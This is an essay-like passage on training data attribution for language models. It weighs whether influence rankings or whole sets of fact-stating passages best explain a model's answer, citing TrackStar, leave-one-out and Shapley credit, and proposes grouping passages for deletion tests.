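Developers who want to know why a model gave an answer have more use for the passages that most affected it than for passages that state it. This is clearest when the answer is wrong. Chang and colleagues' model gave English as the language of "Présent", when the correct answer was French. One of the highest-ranked passages was a website notice that repeats the word "English" many times. A search for passages stating that "Présent" is English would probably find nothing, but the notice at least suggests a cause the developer can test.

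Which passages have the "greatest effect" depends on how we change the training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* points out that deleting a document, changing its weight and replacing part of the training mixture are different interventions, and that an estimate for one doesn't justify conclusions about another. Data that helped to form an ability may also become redundant later in training. Nishida and colleagues found that training examples in the middle of pretraining moved a 1.4-billion-parameter model furthest toward its final parameters. A score computed only at the end, like TrackStar's, could miss such contributions. If 1,000 passages have nearly equal effects, small errors in the scores decide which ten rank highest.

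For a fact with many sources, only the whole set can pass a deletion test, which is the best argument for treating the set as the trace. Sindlinger and colleagues say researchers increasingly question leave-one-out as a target, partly because it neglects group effects. The set also matters to anyone who has to pay the owners of the text, and Shapley shares are one way to divide the credit. But no one can say exactly where the set ends. It should include the Spanish sentence about Curie, and perhaps a page that only calls her a native of the Polish capital. If every page that makes "Warsaw" slightly more likely also belongs, the set could cover a large part of the corpus.

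For a well-known fact, the whole set of passages is still the most defensible answer to what taught the model. Naming ten passages as the most influential suggests a precision that the scores don't have. For rare facts and wrong answers, a few passages may matter more than the rest, so ranking them by effect makes sense. BM25 already works well for checking an answer.

A search tool could meet most of these needs by grouping passages that state the same fact, showing one as an example, and estimating the effect of deleting the group. But checking such an estimate on C4 would require at least one new pretraining run.
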